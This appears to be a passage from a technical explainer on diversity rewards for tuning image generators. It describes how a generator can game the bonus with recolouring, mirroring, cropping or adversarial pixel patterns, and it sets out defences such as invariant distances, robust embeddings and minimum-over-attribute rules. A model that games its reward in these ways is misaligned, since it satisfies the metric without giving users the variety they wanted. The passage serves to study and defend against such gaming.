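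Research on text diversity suggests that formulas have particular trouble distinguishing superficial variation from substantive variation. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 formulas in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* on how well they tracked the number of categories, the balance between them, and how different the categories were from each other. Several formulas beat mean pairwise distance on all three, but the differences between categories were the hardest to track. Four colour schemes of one composition and four separate compositions both form four balanced categories, so a formula could distinguish them only by how different the categories are.

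### Ignoring a declared list of changes

A stronger repair is to undo surface differences before measuring. Developers choose a family $G$ of changes, such as every shift of hue, and use the smallest distance that any of them can produce:

$$d_G(x, y) = \min_{g \in G} d(x, gy)$$

With more invented distances, an orange astronaut compares with other pictures as follows:

| Compared with | Ordinary distance | Minimised over hue |
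|---|---|---|
| Same picture in teal | 0.20 | 0 |
| New composition in teal | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Mirror image | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Slightly cropped copy | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Copy with a second astronaut | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The teal copy now gets no bonus, and the new composition keeps most of its distance. But the last three changes get as large a bonus as before. Mirroring and slight cropping probably reduce the main reward very little, so in the cost model even a small bonus would outweigh the loss. Adding objects is also a realistic next step, since T-DIG's language model began adding people when it was trained for too long.

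Developers can add these changes to the list, but the search soon requires a lot of computation. Twenty hues, two mirror positions and nine crops give 360 versions of each picture, so a group of 24 would need 8,640 embeddings instead of 24. A longer list also removes variety that users want, because moving the subject across the frame changes the layout and a tight crop changes the framing.

The list must also include every combination of the changes on it. If it contains only hue shifts of up to 30 degrees, a picture is at distance 0 from its 30-degree shift, which is at distance 0 from the 60-degree shift, but the original and the 60-degree shift are still some distance apart. Mironov and Prokhorenkova rule out such distances, because two items at distance 0 must be equally far from everything else. The Vendi Score can even be undefined. If the three pairs of pictures have similarities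 of 1, 1 and 0, one eigenvalue is −0.14, which has no real logarithm.

A generator also need not shift every hue equally when it recolours a picture. It might paint the spacesuit teal and leave the face and stars alone. Shifting the whole picture's hue would not undo that exactly, so some distance between the two versions would remain.

Training the embedding to ignore colour avoids the search, because each picture needs only one embedding. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) trained a network to give similar embeddings to a photograph and a copy with randomly altered brightness, contrast, hue and saturation, so that their metric would depend more on a picture's content than on its colours. This training reduces the distance between a typical photograph and its altered copy, but does not guarantee a distance of zero for every picture.

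### Pictures optimised against the metric

A metric can be almost insensitive to colour in ordinary pictures and still respond strongly to it in the pictures a tuned generator makes. Suppose recolouring moves the embedding by 0.01 for 99% of ordinary pictures and by 0.40 for the other 1%. A test on ordinary pictures would report an average of about 0.014, which suggests very low sensitivity to colour. But a diversity bonus rewards large distances, so if the generator sometimes produces pictures like the exceptional 1%, training can make them common. The test average would then no longer describe the generator's output.

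Adversarial attacks, which are small changes chosen to make a network fail, show how extreme the exceptions can be. Ghazanfari and colleagues altered 500 photographs to move each one's DreamSim embedding as far as possible, and the mean distance between a photograph and its altered copy reached 0.6. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel picture, the alteration amounts to about two thirds of one step on a 255-step brightness scale. By comparison, Harrington and colleagues adjusted the starting noise to make groups of visibly different pictures, which had a mean DreamSim distance of 0.457.

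Another attack targeted tests in which a metric picks which of two pictures looks more like a reference picture. Altering the reference cut DreamSim's agreement with people from 96.16% to 46.27%, and to 0.93% when the alteration was four times as large. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) similarly found that changes too small to see often reversed the rankings given by LPIPS and other metrics. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues' *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reported scores between 0% and 1.3% for DINO and several versions of CLIP under attack.

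In principle, a group of identical-looking pictures could earn a large bonus. But the attackers could calculate exactly how each pixel affected the metric and change any pixel. A generator tuned with GRPO receives only a score for each picture and may be unable to produce the necessary patterns. The attacks prove that such pictures exist, but not that a tuning run would produce them. The risk is probably greater when the tuning method passes the metric's gradient back through the generator.

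Developers can make these attacks harder. Croce and colleagues trained versions of CLIP and DINO to resist small alterations, and under attack the new versions still matched human judgments between 52% and 80% of the time. They also matched human judgments more often on unaltered pictures, with one version of CLIP improving from 85.1% to 91.1%.

LipSim agrees with people less often than DreamSim on unaltered pictures (85.58%) but comes with a mathematical guarantee. If someone adds an alteration $\delta$ to picture $x_1$, its distance from another picture $x_2$ satisfies

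$$|d(x_1, x_2) - d(x_1 + \delta, x_2)| \le \|\delta\|_2$$

where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. For visible recolouring, this bound is useless. Raising the red channel by a tenth of its range across a 224 by 224 picture gives $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{50{,}176 \times 0.01} \approx 22.4$, and cosine distance can never exceed 2 anyway. The guarantee limits what invisible changes can earn, but LipSim's insensitivity to visible colour changes rests only on its training.

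Visible noise is a simpler problem. Friedman and Dieng point out that a set of random noise can get a high Vendi Score, because the score compares the items only with each other. Pure noise will usually score low on a reward for quality or prompt match. A good picture with faint grain is less likely to score low, and it could still get some of the diversity bonus if the grain changes its embedding.

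### Specifying what should vary

If the metric takes the user's request as an input, the same recolouring can earn credit for one user's request and none for another's. TPIPS, which Wang and colleagues trained on human judgments of named aspects, is such a metric. A teal copy should earn very little when the requested aspect is pose and a lot when it is colour.

Someone then has to name an aspect for every training prompt, but a language model can do most of that work. Khanuja and colleagues gave a model examples written by people, and it proposed up to four aspects for each of nearly 20,000 prompts.

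Changes in aspects other than the requested one may still raise the TPIPS score. CADS, which never receives the requested aspect, raised the rescaled score on the generator Qwen-Image from 0.124 to 0.293. T-DIG, which does receive it, reached 0.379. A set that varies in every way will also vary in the requested aspect, so much of the CADS gain may be real. Some of it could come from unrelated changes that affect TPIPS, and these scores can't separate the two. Khanuja and colleagues also warn that a model trained on TPIPS may inherit its biases.

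T-DIG uses an extra safeguard when it edits existing pictures. An editing instruction can raise the score by replacing the whole picture, so the reward falls if the DreamSim distance between the edited picture and the original is too large. This limits unrequested changes, but it would also limit new compositions, which need large changes.

MultiMaxPO uses a declared list of wanted kinds instead of a distance. If the list contains sitting, standing and running dogs, a teal copy of a sitting dog should add nothing. But the method needs a score for every kind. It also needs more pictures per prompt than there are kinds at the setting its developers recommend, and four poses, four viewpoints and four layouts make 64 combinations. It doesn't reward variety outside the list, and Onoda and colleagues acknowledge that it can't increase diversity without such a list.

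Recolouring might still earn credit through errors in the scores. In the simplest version of MultiMaxPO, a picture's credit for kind $d$ is its lead over the best of the other pictures:

$$A_i^d = \max\left(0,\; r_d(x_i) - \max_{j \ne i} r_d(x_j)\right)$$

If every dog in the group is sitting, their scores for running should be equally low. But if the classifier rates darker dogs as slightly more likely to be running, the darkest dog gets the credit for running. The version used in training also divides each kind's advantages by their standard deviation within the group, which can magnify that small difference. This is an inference from the formulas, and Onoda and colleagues did not test modes based on pose.

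### Taking the minimum over attributes

Basing the bonus on the least varied attribute, instead of the sum or average, also stops colour from making up for a fixed pose. In the attribute audit of 12 dogs in a park, the average entropy was 1.0 bit, but the minimum was 0 because every dog was sitting. Adding colours would not change the minimum, but drawing six of the dogs running would raise it to 0.41 bits, because breed would then be the least varied attribute.

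The drawback appears in the cost model, where full structural variation lowered the main reward by 0.5 and full surface variation lowered it by 0.05. If the bonus depends on the smaller of the two amounts of variation, the generator must vary both, which lowers the main reward by 0.55. Variation therefore increases the total reward only when the bonus weight $\lambda$ exceeds 0.55. At a weight of 0.3, where the original formula encouraged recolouring, the minimum rule stops the gaming but encourages no variation at all.

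The list of attributes also has to suit the prompt. If the prompt asks for a sitting dog, pose should not vary, and including it would keep the bonus at zero. Attributes with more possible values can reach higher entropy, so developers would need to put the entropies on a common scale. A generator could still make the easiest change within each attribute, such as mirroring the image to earn credit for pose.

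### Other metrics and reference pictures

Developers could also compute the distance with several embeddings and reward only the smallest result. A trick would then earn little unless it worked on every embedding, as a recolouring might. This method requires computing several embeddings for each picture, and metrics that share components, such as DreamSim and CLIP, give less protection than the same number of independent ones.

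Held-out metrics don't affect the reward, so they can reveal gaming but not discourage it during training. They also lose some of their independence if developers repeatedly choose training settings that improve them.

An earlier approach compares the generated pictures with real ones. In 2024, Miao, Wang and colleagues, in *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded generators for matching a small, varied reference set. One of their rewards uses a standard measure of the difference between two collections, the maximum mean discrepancy:

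$$r = 2\,\bar K(\text{generated}, \text{reference}) - \bar K(\text{generated}, \text{generated}) - \bar K(\text{reference}, \text{reference})$$

Here $\bar K$ is the average similarity between pictures, computed from Inception or CLIP features. The program computes each picture's reward by removing that picture from the set and measuring how much the score changes.

This reward limits how much recolouring can raise the score. Suppose the reference set contains two compositions, each equally often in orange and teal, and similarity is 1 for matching pictures, 0.5 if only the composition or the colour matches, and 0 otherwise. Over many samples, a generator that always draws the same picture scores −0.5. Drawing one composition equally often in both colours raises the score to −0.25, and drawing all four combinations equally often raises it to 0. Recolouring therefore gives half of the possible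 improvement, and using a colour missing from the reference set would give less.

Miao and colleagues used about 50 reference photographs per ImageNet category in their reward, and recall rose from 36.15% to 47.66%. However, they report the same recall and precision for a separate image-selection experiment, so one of the results may be a copying error. Their example of the added variety is more diverse backgrounds, which could be mostly superficial variation.

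The method needs suitable reference pictures for every kind of prompt, and it can discourage good compositions that are missing from the reference set. It also matches embeddings rather than the pictures themselves, so a generator could earn much of the reward by matching the backgrounds if the embedding responds more to background than to pose.

### Making gaming cost more than real variety

A metric can be useful without making gaming impossible. In the cost model, structural variation becomes worthwhile at a lower bonus weight than recolouring does once the embedding's response to recolouring falls below 0.1.

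The less a change lowers the reward before the diversity bonus is added, the closer to zero the embedding's response to it must be. If mirroring lowers that reward by 0.001, a fiftieth as much as recolouring, the response to mirroring must be below 0.002. Minimising the distance over a short list of such changes makes sense, because it can remove the credit for them completely. A new background probably lowers the reward more, so a smaller reduction in the embedding's response might be enough. Developers can set these limits only for changes whose effect on the reward they have measured, and an overlooked change that barely lowers the reward could still be the first to gain more from the bonus than it loses.

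They can also change the main reward so that it penalises structural variation less. If the penalty fell from 0.5 to 0.1, then even with the original embedding, new compositions would become worthwhile at a bonus weight of just over 0.1, before recolouring did at 0.17. D²-Align's correction to a preference reward may be an example, since it raised DanceGRPO's layout score without any diversity bonus. It also raised the tonal score, so it may have reduced the penalty on some surface changes too.
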